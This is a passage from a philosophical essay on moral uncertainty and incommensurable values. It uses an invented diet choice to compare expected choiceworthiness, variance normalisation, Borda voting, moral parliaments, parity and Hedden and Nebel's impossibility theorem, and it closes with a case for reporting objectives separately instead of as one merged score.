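The same problem arises inside the harm column, because someone has to decide how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. People disagree about what a being needs to have welfare at all. Some think simple feelings are enough, while others require self-awareness or the ability to judge one's own life.

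Suppose we have a credence of 0.8 in an easy standard and 0.2 in a demanding one. Humans meet both standards, and chickens meet only the easy one. On the easy standard, a chicken's welfare matters as much as a human's. It is tempting to conclude that a chicken's expected moral weight is 80 per cent of a human's. But if welfare on the demanding standard is worth m times as much as welfare on the easy one, then

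chicken ÷ human = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2m).

The credences barely constrain the result, which is 80 per cent if m is 1, about 0.0004 per cent if m is a million, and above 99.99 per cent if m is one ten-thousandth.

A little doubt about the facts can rule out the lowest expected weights. If chickens have a 1 per cent chance of meeting the demanding standard, their expected weight is at least 1 per cent of a human's, however large m is. If all the uncertainty were factual, and chickens were 80 per cent likely to meet whichever standard was correct, their expected weight would be 80 per cent of a human's for any m.

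This weakens the lesson of Sophie's dinner, because the kind of uncertainty can matter a great deal. When we are unsure about facts, we can usually still measure value on one scale, but when we are unsure about morality, we may have no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues can accept this, since they recommend treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike only when choiceworthiness is comparable across theories. But Sophie may not know whether it is comparable until she knows what she is unsure about.

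### When an unlikely theory decides everything

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with high enough stakes can determine the choice even if it is probably false. Someone with only 1 per cent credence in the harm view should go vegan if k is above about 289. Makins calls this swamping, and other philosophers call it fanaticism. He also points out that it comes from the rule's sensitivity to stakes, which is part of its appeal. Drivers wear seatbelts although they will probably not crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still give it up in case it is a grave wrong. A rule that takes account of high stakes in these cases will also do so when the stakes are enormous and the theory is hard to believe.

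MacAskill and colleagues think that critics often apply the rule too crudely. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that failing to give to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Someone with slight credence in this view may also have some credence that they ought to spend the money on themselves or their family. The stakes on both sides matter, so slight credence in Singer's view doesn't necessarily mean that they must give away much of their income.

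MacAskill and colleagues suppose that a donation of $3,200 saves a life. They think it would clearly be wrong to refuse to spend that much to save a child who had a one-in-ten chance of drowning, but they are much less sure when the chance is one in a hundred. They conclude that someone with at least 10 per cent credence in Singer's view should give, and that someone with less than 1 per cent may be right to keep the money.

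This reply works when an ordinary moral judgement puts some limit on the exchange rate. It helps less against a theory whose stakes have no upper limit. Infinite stakes are a worse problem, because the expected choiceworthiness of an option is undefined if the option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another.

Makins proposes replacing the theories' scores with the person's own desires. For each diet, the person would ask how much they would want it if the harm view were true, and how much if the effort view were true. The answers are on one scale because they come from one person, and they need not become enormous just because a theory's numbers do. However, they reflect self-interest as well as moral commitment, so two people with the same moral beliefs could get different verdicts because one of them cares less about morality. That may be acceptable in a theory of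 rational choice, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what they morally ought to do.

### Giving each theory an equal say

If nothing determines the exchange rate, we can still choose one that gives equally likely theories the same influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory. Among the omnivorous, reduced-meat and vegan diets, penalties run from 24 to 64 on the harm view and from 34 to 74 on the effort view. Both ranges are 40 points, so the exchange rate k is 1 and the reduced-meat diet ranks first.

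MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories on which nearly every act is either fine or terrible. They imagine a woman with 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. Her remaining 1 per cent is in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If we match the ranges of the two theories across all possible choices, a lie becomes as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban on lying were 0.000001 per cent.

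They prefer to match the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far a theory is from that. The standard deviation of the three diets' scores is about 16.8 on the harm view and 17.8 on the effort view. Dividing the second by the first gives a k of about 1.06, and the reduced-meat diet again ranks first.

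Sepielli doubts that either method solves the problem. Both impose an exchange rate from outside instead of discovering how the theories compare, so what a person ought to do depends partly on which method they picked. He also does not accept the appeal to fairness, because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that equal influence would be a poor guide to how theories really compare. They recommend variance only where there is no true rate to find and any other choice would favour one theory for no reason. Their defence therefore does not cover the person who is certain how bad effort is, for whom k is 6 and a k of 1.06 would be wrong.

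Both methods also depend on which options are listed. Putting the animal-based diet back, with its penalties of 95 on the harm view and 70 on the effort view, lowers the exchange rates.

| Method | k with three diets | k with four diets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Equal variance | 1.06 | 0.65 |

At equal credence, the reduced-meat diet still ranks first. But on either method, someone with 75 per cent credence in the harm view should choose the vegan diet from the list of three and the reduced-meat diet from the list of four. Adding a diet that is worse than the omnivorous one on both views has changed the choice between two others. Oddities like this are hard to avoid, because social choice theorists have proved that no rule for combining scores on unlike scales can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

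Matching the variance across every conceivable option would keep k fixed, but nobody knows how the vegan diet compares with all of them. Partly for that reason, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour using only the available options.

### Following the likeliest theory, or striking a bargain

Some philosophers avoid exchange rates by following whichever theory they find most likely. Under this rule, a person would go vegan with 51 per cent credence in the harm view and eat the omnivorous diet with 49 per cent, but would never choose the reduced-meat diet, which is second best on both views. MacAskill and colleagues think this rule ignores sensible compromises. In one of their cases, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she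 should choose the third, even though she is certain it is not the best.

The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose somebody has 60 per cent credence in the harm view and 40 per cent in the effort view, then notices that the harm view has two versions with slightly different weights. If they find the versions equally likely, each now has 30 per cent, and the effort view becomes the favourite without any new argument for it.

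Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, treat two versions of a theory as one only if the person is certain that they will never disagree about a choice the person faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides most people's credence among many theories, each with a tiny share. Someone could have 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, and would have to follow utilitarianism even if all 98 versions favoured a different option.

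A moral parliament allows compromise. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. In one version, they negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. In the diet example, equal credence means an even chance of the vegan or the omnivorous diet, with an expected cost of 44 on the harm view and 54 on the effort view. The reduced-meat diet has lower costs on both views, 36 and 39, so both sides should accept it. The same holds for any credence in the harm view between 12.5 and 70 per cent. The calculation doesn't need k, because each delegate compares costs only within one view.

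Bargaining theory makes the negotiation more exact. John Nash's solution picks the option with the largest product of gains, where a gain is how much an option improves on the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Compared with the even lottery, the reduced-meat diet gains 8 points on the harm view and 15 on the effort view, for a product of 120. Multiplying the harm view's scores by any positive number would multiply every product by that number, so the same option would win.

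The result depends on the fallback, however. If the fallback is the omnivorous diet the person already eats, no deal is possible, because that diet is already the best one on the effort view. The choice of fallback can therefore matter as much as the choice of k. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked out a version of the method for moral uncertainty, also concluded that it was not completely immune to swamping.

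### Credences that change with the situation

All these methods use one credence for each theory. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credence should sometimes vary from one action to another, because some theories are harder to apply than others. They consider AI systems that act on the moral views of many people, and their credences represent the share of people who favour each theory. Such a system can follow a rule like "rescue anyone in immediate danger" while knowing little about the future, but it has to make predictions to work out which act will do the most good, and these may be poor if it has little time or computing power.

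In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that calculates consequences directly and 0.4 in a theory that applies rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise. Saving the left room scores higher under both theories, 1 to 0 under the first and 4 to 3 under the second.

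Szabo and Modgil then reduce the credence in any evaluation that relies on the robot's poor predictions. Both theories' evaluations of the left room rely on them, so their relative weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the second theory has a reliable rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to about 0.87 and the room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot goes right, although going left is better on both theories.

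This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires ranking one option above another if every theory does. Ordinary expected choiceworthiness satisfies the principle because each theory has the same weight for both options. Szabo and Modgil do not regard the violation as a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women did better than men within departments but had a lower overall admission rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

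The robot's choice also depends on each theory's zero point, which an interval scale does not fix. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores makes them 1 and 0. The gap between the rooms is the same, but the left room now totals 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. With a single credence per theory, subtracting 3 would lower both totals equally and leave the choice unchanged. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore needs theories with comparable levels of choiceworthiness as well as comparable units, a requirement that is harder to justify. A simpler response to bad predictions would be to treat them as factual uncertainty and revise the scores for the left room.

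### Theories that only rank options

Some moral theories have no scores to multiply. MacAskill and colleagues think Immanuel Kant's ethics is probably one of them. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of those two gaps is bigger. For such theories they borrow a voting method, the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The person multiplies each option's points by their credence in the theory, then adds up the results across theories.

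They illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens to riot if he goes free. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

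If Julia followed the most likely theory, she would convict an innocent man. If she used the Borda rule instead, she would order a retrial, which ranks first or second on every theory.

The Borda rule ties the three diets when the two views have equal credence. The harm view ranks them vegan, reduced-meat, omnivorous, and the effort view ranks them in reverse, so every diet scores zero. The reduced-meat diet gets no credit for being close to the best on both views, because the rule ignores the size of the gaps. MacAskill and colleagues would not use the rule here, since both views have scores. They accept such ties when theories only rank options. Preferring the middle option would be a kind of caution about risk, and they see no more reason to build that caution into the Borda rule than into expected choiceworthiness.

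Borda results can also depend on how we divide up the options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a large man in front of it. With one set of credences, the rule ranks diverting the train first if the switch moves only one way, but ranks doing nothing first if the switch can move left or right with the same effect. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its influence. This does not help when a new option differs from the existing ones. If we add the animal-based diet to the other three, the tie breaks and the vegan diet drops behind the other two original diets, because the animal-based diet ranks above it on the effort view.

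Theories come in more than two kinds. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that some only divide acts into permissible and impermissible, as a rule against ever eating animals would. Others have several dimensions of value or allow infinite amounts of it. One response is to add structure to the simpler theories so that every theory has scores, and another is to discard information from the richer ones. Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages, starting with those of the same kind, but calls this only the least bad approach.

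Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argues that Borda points misrepresent theories that only rank options, because equal steps in points imply equal gaps between the options. Carr also doubts that any credible theory is a pure ranking. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it would leave open whether the bombing is much worse or only slightly worse, which Carr finds absurd. Carr thinks theories that seem only to rank options are more likely to have imprecise scores, like the latitude of Chile, which is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south.

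A decision rule can sometimes give a clear verdict using imprecise scores instead of invented exact ones. But the less precise the scores are, the fewer options the rule can exclude. For theories that really only rank options, Carr accepts that the usable rules would generally forbid only dominated options. If the harm view and the effort view were pure rankings, such a rule would forbid the animal-based diet and permit the other three.

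## The case that some values have no common measure

If every option has an exact overall score, each must score higher than, lower than, or the same as any other. Many philosophers think some real choices fit none of these three cases.

Saying that two options cannot be compared is a stronger claim than saying that their values share no unit. Nobody can say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, and Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls this lack of a unit "incommensurability". But people can often rank options without one. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, compares a society whose citizens have basic liberties and enough wealth with a richer society that lacks those liberties. We can prefer the free society without working out how much money free speech is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses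 the word in the stronger sense, for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

### A lawyer and a clarinettist

The small-improvement argument is the best-known argument that such pairs exist. It uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and it has four steps.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
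2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then beat the musical one, which step 3 denies. So the original careers are not equally good.

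Weighted totals cannot reproduce this pattern. The omnivorous and vegan diets tied at 49 under the averaged harm and effort weights, which put 0.35 on effort. If a new shop makes the vegan diet one point easier, its total falls to 48.65 and it wins. Yet someone torn between the two diets would probably still be torn after the shop opened. A defender of scores can reply that this person was never at an exact tie, but that would mean one diet was already better and the person couldn't tell which.

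Similar arguments about preferences are older than Raz's. In 1958 R. Duncan Luce published one he credited to Howard Raiffa, who later wrote the textbook on additive scores with Ralph Keeney.

### Five explanations

Philosophers have explained such cases in at least five ways, with different consequences for anyone who publishes an exact score.

| Explanation | How the two careers compare | What an exact overall score would be |
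|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we do not know which | Correct in principle, though perhaps impossible to find |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether one is better or they are equal | One of several acceptable ways to make "better" precise |
| Imprecise equality | They are equally good, but only roughly | More exact than the values themselves |
| Parity | They stand in a fourth relation | Misleading, since numbers allow only three relations |
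| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between them | An invention, with nothing to measure |

If the problem is ignorance, moral uncertainty is the whole difficulty, and people could assign credences to the possible weights, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that a judge who worked long enough on a hard case would nearly always find one side slightly stronger, because an exact balance would be a great coincidence. Boot replies that if complexity were the obstacle, simpler cases should be easier, but people are just as stuck in thought experiments with only two values. This reply is stronger against the view that people don't know the details than against the view that they don't know the weights, which are just as hard to know in a simple case.

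John Broome and others prefer to explain the cases by vagueness. It is indeterminate whether some men are bald, however carefully we count their hairs, and "better" may be vague in the same way. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare Bill, who has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, with a series of versions of Suzy. Every version has somewhat weaker muscles and bones than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the last. Suzy starts out less healthy than Bill and ends up healthier, but there is no clear point at which she overtakes him. They suggest that the word "healthy" allows several ways of combining the two kinds of health.

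The diets show how this can account for the small-improvement argument. Suppose the weights that emphasise harm and the weights that emphasise effort are both acceptable ways to make "better diet" precise. Lower totals are better, so the vegan diet beats the omnivorous diet on the harm weights, 24 to 64, and loses on the effort weights, 74 to 34. Making the vegan diet one point easier lowers its totals to 23.9 and 73.4, which beats the original vegan diet on both sets of weights but still loses to the omnivorous diet on the effort weights. This is the pattern in Raz's example, although each set of weights gives a complete ranking.

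Broome also argued that we should reject incommensurability because it is incompatible with vagueness. His argument depends on a technical principle about comparative words, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to that principle. A simpler argument is that everybody already accepts vagueness, so if vagueness explains the cases, we don't need incommensurability as well.

Derek Parfit thought that some things are imprecisely equal. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but need not be better than the novelist. Parfit denied that this imprecision was due to vague words or missing knowledge, and wrote that it "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

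Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every way two things can compare. In her view, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are too different to be equally creative, but we can still compare them and say that they are "on a par".

Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. It uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

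We can build the same kind of chain for diets. A diet that scores 100 on harm, health risk and effort is clearly worse than the vegan diet. We can turn it into the omnivorous diet one point at a time, with 30 steps on harm, 30 on health risk and 90 on effort. If no single point can destroy comparability, the omnivorous and vegan diets are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". One extra hair never seems to make a bald man not bald, so by similar reasoning a bald man who grew hairs one at a time would stay bald. Chang anticipated the objection and argued that "comparable" is not vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

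In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang argues that ranges of scores cannot represent parity. The range view, which may appeal to people who accept imprecise equality or parity, replaces each option's exact score with a range and counts one option as better exactly when its whole range is higher. Suppose a small raise would not make the lawyer's career better than the clarinettist's, or the clarinettist's better than the lawyer's. Each raise still improves the career that receives it, so the better-paid clarinettist's range lies wholly above the original clarinettist's, and the better-paid lawyer's lies wholly above the original lawyer's. Because the better-paid lawyer's career is not better than the original clarinettist's, the original clarinettist's range must reach at least the bottom of the better-paid lawyer's. The better-paid clarinettist's range therefore lies wholly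 above the original lawyer's, which makes the better-paid clarinettist's career better and contradicts the supposition.

Ranges can also obscure easy comparisons. Across the two sets of weights, the vegan diet totals 24 to 74 and its easier version 23.9 to 73.4. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the easier version is better under both sets of weights.

### When a large improvement is not enough

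Boot defends a form of incomparability by arguing that even a large improvement to one option may not settle a choice. He imagines 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and a budget for 500 treatments. Treating the severely ill gains one quality-adjusted life year per patient, or 500 in total. Treating the others gains two each, or 1,000 in total. Boot thinks that neither policy is better. He finds it plausible that treating the milder cases would still not be better if it gained 2,000 years. If so, the original policies were not even roughly equal, because doubling the benefit of one of two roughly equal policies should make it clearly better.

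Parfit accepted similar cases. He thought a person might rationally save their own life instead of the lives of strangers, whether there were two or two thousand, and he called the comparison very imprecise. Boot replies that a relation that still holds after a thousandfold improvement in one option cannot be a kind of equality.

Boot also cites a study by Erik Nord, who asked people, including medical professionals, how much total benefit they would sacrifice to give priority to the worst-off. Their answers implied weights that differed by a factor of 70. These results fit ignorance or vagueness as well as they fit incomparability. Boot admits that disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, and the respondents did give answers from which Nord could infer weights.

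For someone who publishes scores, the size of the disagreement may matter more than its explanation. An exact score will seldom mislead anyone if reasonable weights differ by a few per cent, but if they differ by a factor of 70, choosing the weight may amount to choosing the policy.

### Refusing to compare

Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks this is partly because of what accepting would symbolise. In his view, people are capable of companionship only if they believe that it is incommensurable with money. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. He thinks someone who takes the money may have a fulfilling life in many ways,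 but is not capable of this kind of companionship.

Chang replies that incomparability is symmetric, whereas the relation between friendship and money is not. People who would refuse to sell a friendship might happily pay to gain one, if that were possible. She calls this relation "emphatic comparability", meaning that friendship is worth more than money up to some threshold, which may be very high. She also objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions, such as marriage, a person takes part in.

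Elizabeth Anderson bases a similar view on the purposes of comparison. She thinks that if comparing the overall worth of two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is worth more. Ranking every work of art by its intrinsic value, for example, would in her view be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". She also imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. This person would normally ask what they owe their mother and their friend, not which relationship has more value. Chang answers that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, and that two goods can be comparable without having any particular value in common.

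The Kenyan respondents who would not trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers may have been refusing a comparison in this way. But a charity with a fixed budget still has to choose between health and cash programmes, so comparing them has a practical purpose. By Anderson's test, that is a reason to compare them.

Chang doubts that values have fixed places in an abstract ranking. She imagines an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works only 16, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor is not mistaken about the value of life, because a balanced life matters too. Even if we can compare life and pleasure in each situation, we may not be able to do so with one fixed weight.

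### Does "better" always give a ranking?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the logic of comparative words rules out incomparability. They defend the principle that if we can assess two things for some quality, at least one of them has at least as much of it as the other. Numbers have no height, so the principle does not require the square root of two to be taller or shorter than the Eiffel Tower. The principle also applies only when a word keeps the same meaning throughout. A seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, because "long" refers to time in one case and distance in the other. Chang counts as an opponent of the principle, even though she says that things on a par are comparable.

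Dorr and colleagues treat the principle as part of the same logic as transitivity. They borrow an example in which someone hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. The listener can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

Some of their arguments use a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. This principle threatens incomparability. Suppose that one career as a clarinettist is just good enough to count as good, that a slightly worse one is not, and that a legal career is incomparable with both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse musical career. If it is not good, the better musical career is better than the legal one. Either way, the legal career cannot be incomparable with both.

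*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist them is to reject the principle, which means accepting that a good career may be no better than one that is not good. That sounds odd, but "good" is so vague that our reactions to such sentences may be unreliable. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl note that linguists who study comparatives widely assume comparability. They also derive further controversial conclusions from comparability, and acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat them as arguments against it.

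Even if comparability is true, it does not justify any particular score. One of two diets might be at least as good as the other even though it is indeterminate which one, a view to which D'Ambrosio and Hedden are sympathetic. The logic of "better" also doesn't determine how much effort a given reduction in harm is worth.

### A theorem about unlike scales

A different challenge comes from the mathematics of measurement. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) derive an impossibility theorem from Anna Khmelnitskaya's work in social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into one ranking. They treat each dimension of a concept such as "good" or "democratic" as a voter. But the dimensions of a concept may have different types of scale, whereas welfare plausibly has the same type for every voter.

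Suppose that the choice of diet depends on harm and tradition. We measure harm on a ratio scale, as kilograms of greenhouse gas a week. Tradition is how well a diet keeps up a family's customs, and the family can put diets in order on this but cannot say how large the gaps are. Suppose also that we cannot compare amounts of harm with amounts of tradition. According to the theorem, no rule can give a complete and transitive ranking of three or more options in such a case and meet all of these conditions:

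| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of scores | It gives a ranking even if the most traditional diet does the least harm |
| Pareto indifference | Options with identical scores are equally good | Two diets with the same emissions and the same degree of tradition tie |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two options depends only on their own scores | A new diet on the list cannot reverse the order of two others |
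| Weak Pareto | An option that is better on every dimension is better overall | A diet with lower emissions and more tradition wins |
| Continuity | Small enough changes in scores cannot overturn a win | If a diet wins, it still wins with a tiny amount of extra emissions |
| Informational invariance | Rescaling any group of dimensions in a way its scale allows does not change the ranking | Changing kilograms to pounds, or tradition scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 50, makes no difference |
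| No dictatorial group | No group of comparable dimensions settles every comparison alone | Neither harm nor tradition decides everything |

The case with only two values, harm and tradition, shows why compromises fail. Informational invariance means that the rule can use only the ratio between two diets' emissions and which diet is more traditional. Any compromise must therefore rank the more traditional diet higher unless it emits more than k times as much as the other, for some number k.

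Suppose k is 2. Take three diets that emit 20, 30 and 45 kilograms, each more traditional than the last. The 30-kilogram diet beats the 20-kilogram diet, and the 45-kilogram diet beats the 30-kilogram diet, because each emits only 1.5 times as much as the diet it beats. But the 45-kilogram diet loses to the 20-kilogram diet, because it emits 2.25 times as much, so the ranking is circular.

The same problem arises for any k above 1 if emissions rise by a factor just below k at each step. The only rules left are to always prefer the lower-emission diet (k = 1) or to always prefer the more traditional one, however much it emits. Continuity then rules out using the other value even to break ties. For example, if tradition decided between two diets with equal emissions, the slightest extra emission could reverse the result.

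Christian List's *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004) shows that, under similar conditions, one dimension of welfare dominates when there is too little comparability between dimensions. Hedden and Nebel regard such results as a serious threat, because something that never affects whether one diet is better than another is hardly a dimension of how good a diet is.

### Ways round the theorem

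One response is to give up completeness and rank two diets only when one is at least as good as the other on every dimension. This meets the other conditions, but leaves the omnivorous, reduced-meat and vegan diets unranked. Hedden and Nebel are reluctant to accept it because they think all comparatives are complete, a view Nebel defends in joint work with Dorr and Zuehl. People who find Raz's example convincing have less reason to object to giving up completeness.

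Giving up continuity allows one dimension to have strict priority over another. Tradition, for example, might only break ties between diets that do equal harm. Hedden and Nebel think strict priority suits a few concepts but would be absurd for many others. On one theory, the laws of nature belong to the description of the world that best balances simplicity and information. Strict priority for simplicity would leave only truths of logic as laws, while strict priority for information would make every fact a law. With more dimensions, priority can alternate between groups of them, but a tiny loss on one dimension can still outweigh any gain on the others.

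A rule can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the independence condition. The Borda rule does this, which is why adding the animal-based diet broke the tie between the other three. Susan Hurley, whom Hedden and Nebel discuss, suggested that facts outside the dimensions might change the dimensions' weights. For example, equality might matter more when somebody falls below a minimum standard of living. Hedden and Nebel reply that the number of people below the minimum may simply be another dimension. But the new dimension may then depend on the old ones, which would violate the proof's assumption that the scores can vary freely.

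We could also allow comparisons between dimensions. List found that a range of rules becomes possible with enough comparability, both between people and between dimensions. Hedden and Nebel consider it nonsensical to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure they feel, but I think they dismiss such comparisons too quickly.

Swing weighting only requires people to judge whether one improvement matters more than another, which they can often do. But their answers express judgements about value, not a measurement available beforehand.

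### Quantities instead of numbers

Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject informational invariance. The condition seems obvious because changing kilograms to pounds should not change which diet is better. Combined with the other conditions, however, it also covers real changes in the quantities being measured. Suppose two people measure some boxes, and one's numbers are twice the other's. They may disagree about the size of the boxes, or one may be using inches and the other half-inches. The theorem's framework contains only numbers, so it represents both cases the same way.

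Two of the conditions therefore conflict. Independence is plausible only if the same number always stands for the same real amount, while informational invariance is plausible only if that number can stand for different amounts because the units may have changed.

Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they represent, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Changing the unit then makes no difference, because 5 kilograms and about 11 pounds are the same mass. In these terms, the invariance condition requires that doubling every diet's actual emissions leave the ranking unchanged, which there is much less reason to accept.

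Without the condition, a rule can let both values matter. Hedden and Nebel give a toy example, adapted here to diets. Each diet gets points for its degree of tradition, minus its emissions divided by some fixed amount c, and the diet with the highest total wins. In an invented case, the vegan diet emits 20 kilograms and is low on tradition, the reduced-meat diet emits 40 and is medium, and the omnivorous diet emits 60 and is high.

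| Points for low, medium and high tradition | c | Vegan | Reduced-meat | Omnivorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4 | 10 kg | −2 | **−1** | −2 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 10 kg | −2 | −3 | **−1** |
| 0, 3, 4 | 5 kg | **−4** | −5 | −8 |

Switching to pounds changes nothing, because c becomes about 22 pounds instead of 10 kilograms. But if every diet's emissions really doubled, the totals in the first row would become −4, −5 and −8, and the vegan diet would rank first. This seems reasonable, since more harm would be at stake but the same amount of tradition.

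Hedden and Nebel mention three other possible defences of informational invariance. Perhaps we could not tell apart two situations that differ only by such a rescaling, so the correct ranking would be unknowable without the condition. Perhaps the situations are not really different. Or perhaps rules that satisfy the condition are simpler.

It is hard to believe that we could not detect a doubling of emissions or that it would not be a real change. Scientists can measure the gas, and twice as much of it causes more warming. Simplicity is a weak defence if the simplest rules ignore either harm or tradition completely.

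The defences are stronger for tradition, because if tradition is only an order, it is unclear what it would mean for every diet to become more traditional while the order stayed the same. But an ordinal scale can have fixed reference points. Geologists using the Mohs scale, for example, can recognise the same hardness in different places by testing samples against standard minerals, and a family could similarly use particular meals as standards. Hedden and Nebel's reply therefore seems to work for tradition too, if such standards exist.

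Their reply answers an argument that a sensible ranking is impossible, but it does not supply the weights. All three rows of the table use the same emissions and rank the options the same way on tradition, yet each has a different winner. Hedden and Nebel do not defend any particular rule, and they allow that it may be indeterminate which rule fits a given concept. A family arguing over whether c should be 5 or 10 kilograms has to judge how much harm a tradition is worth, and measuring emissions more carefully cannot settle that. If Raz is right, there may be no exact answer.

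## The case for reporting objectives separately

An analyst can refuse to publish an overall score without agreeing with Raz. Someone who believes there is a correct exchange rate between harm and tradition may still think that nobody knows it well enough to publish it, or that an analyst should not choose it for other people. The case for separate reporting is about what to publish, and readers still have to pick a diet.

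### Popa's three curves

Popa had two reasons for not merging the curves. Merging them requires weights, so publishing a merged curve could endorse a particular set of weights, a choice Popa had deliberately left open. It could also suggest more numerical precision than the curves were meant to have. An analyst can fix either problem without fixing the other. Publishing one merged curve with a wide blurred band would look suitably vague but still endorse one set of weights. If the analyst instead published a dozen merged curves, each with different weights, this would avoid endorsing any one set, but each curve might look too exact.

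One reader thought that even the separate curves showed too much confidence about the relative sizes of harm, health risk and effort, and that the essay would be better without the drawing. Popa agreed that any such drawing carries this risk, but thought the framework would be much harder to grasp without one. Popa also pointed to a note explaining that each curve has its own vertical scale, so their relative heights don't represent weights.

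The reader has a point, because curves on the same axes encourage the comparisons that the note rules out. Each curve has its own scale, so the point where two curves cross is meaningless. If we plot the invented scores from the diet table, the effort curve rises above the harm curve just before the reduced-meat diet, which looks like the point where a diet becomes more trouble than it is worth. If we halve every effort score, which is just as legitimate, the curves cross somewhere between the reduced-meat and vegan diets instead. Three small charts side by side would show the same information without the crossing.

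### Certainty that the evidence does not support

The economist Charles Manski has a similar worry about precision. He accuses policy analysts of "incredible certitude" because they routinely publish exact predictions based on limited data and unsupported assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates his list of the practices responsible, which includes conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be. In Manski's best-known example, the US Congressional Budget Office forecast in March 2010 that new health-care laws would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. He thinks analysts express such certainty partly because an impatient public rewards simple analyses and unequivocal recommendations.

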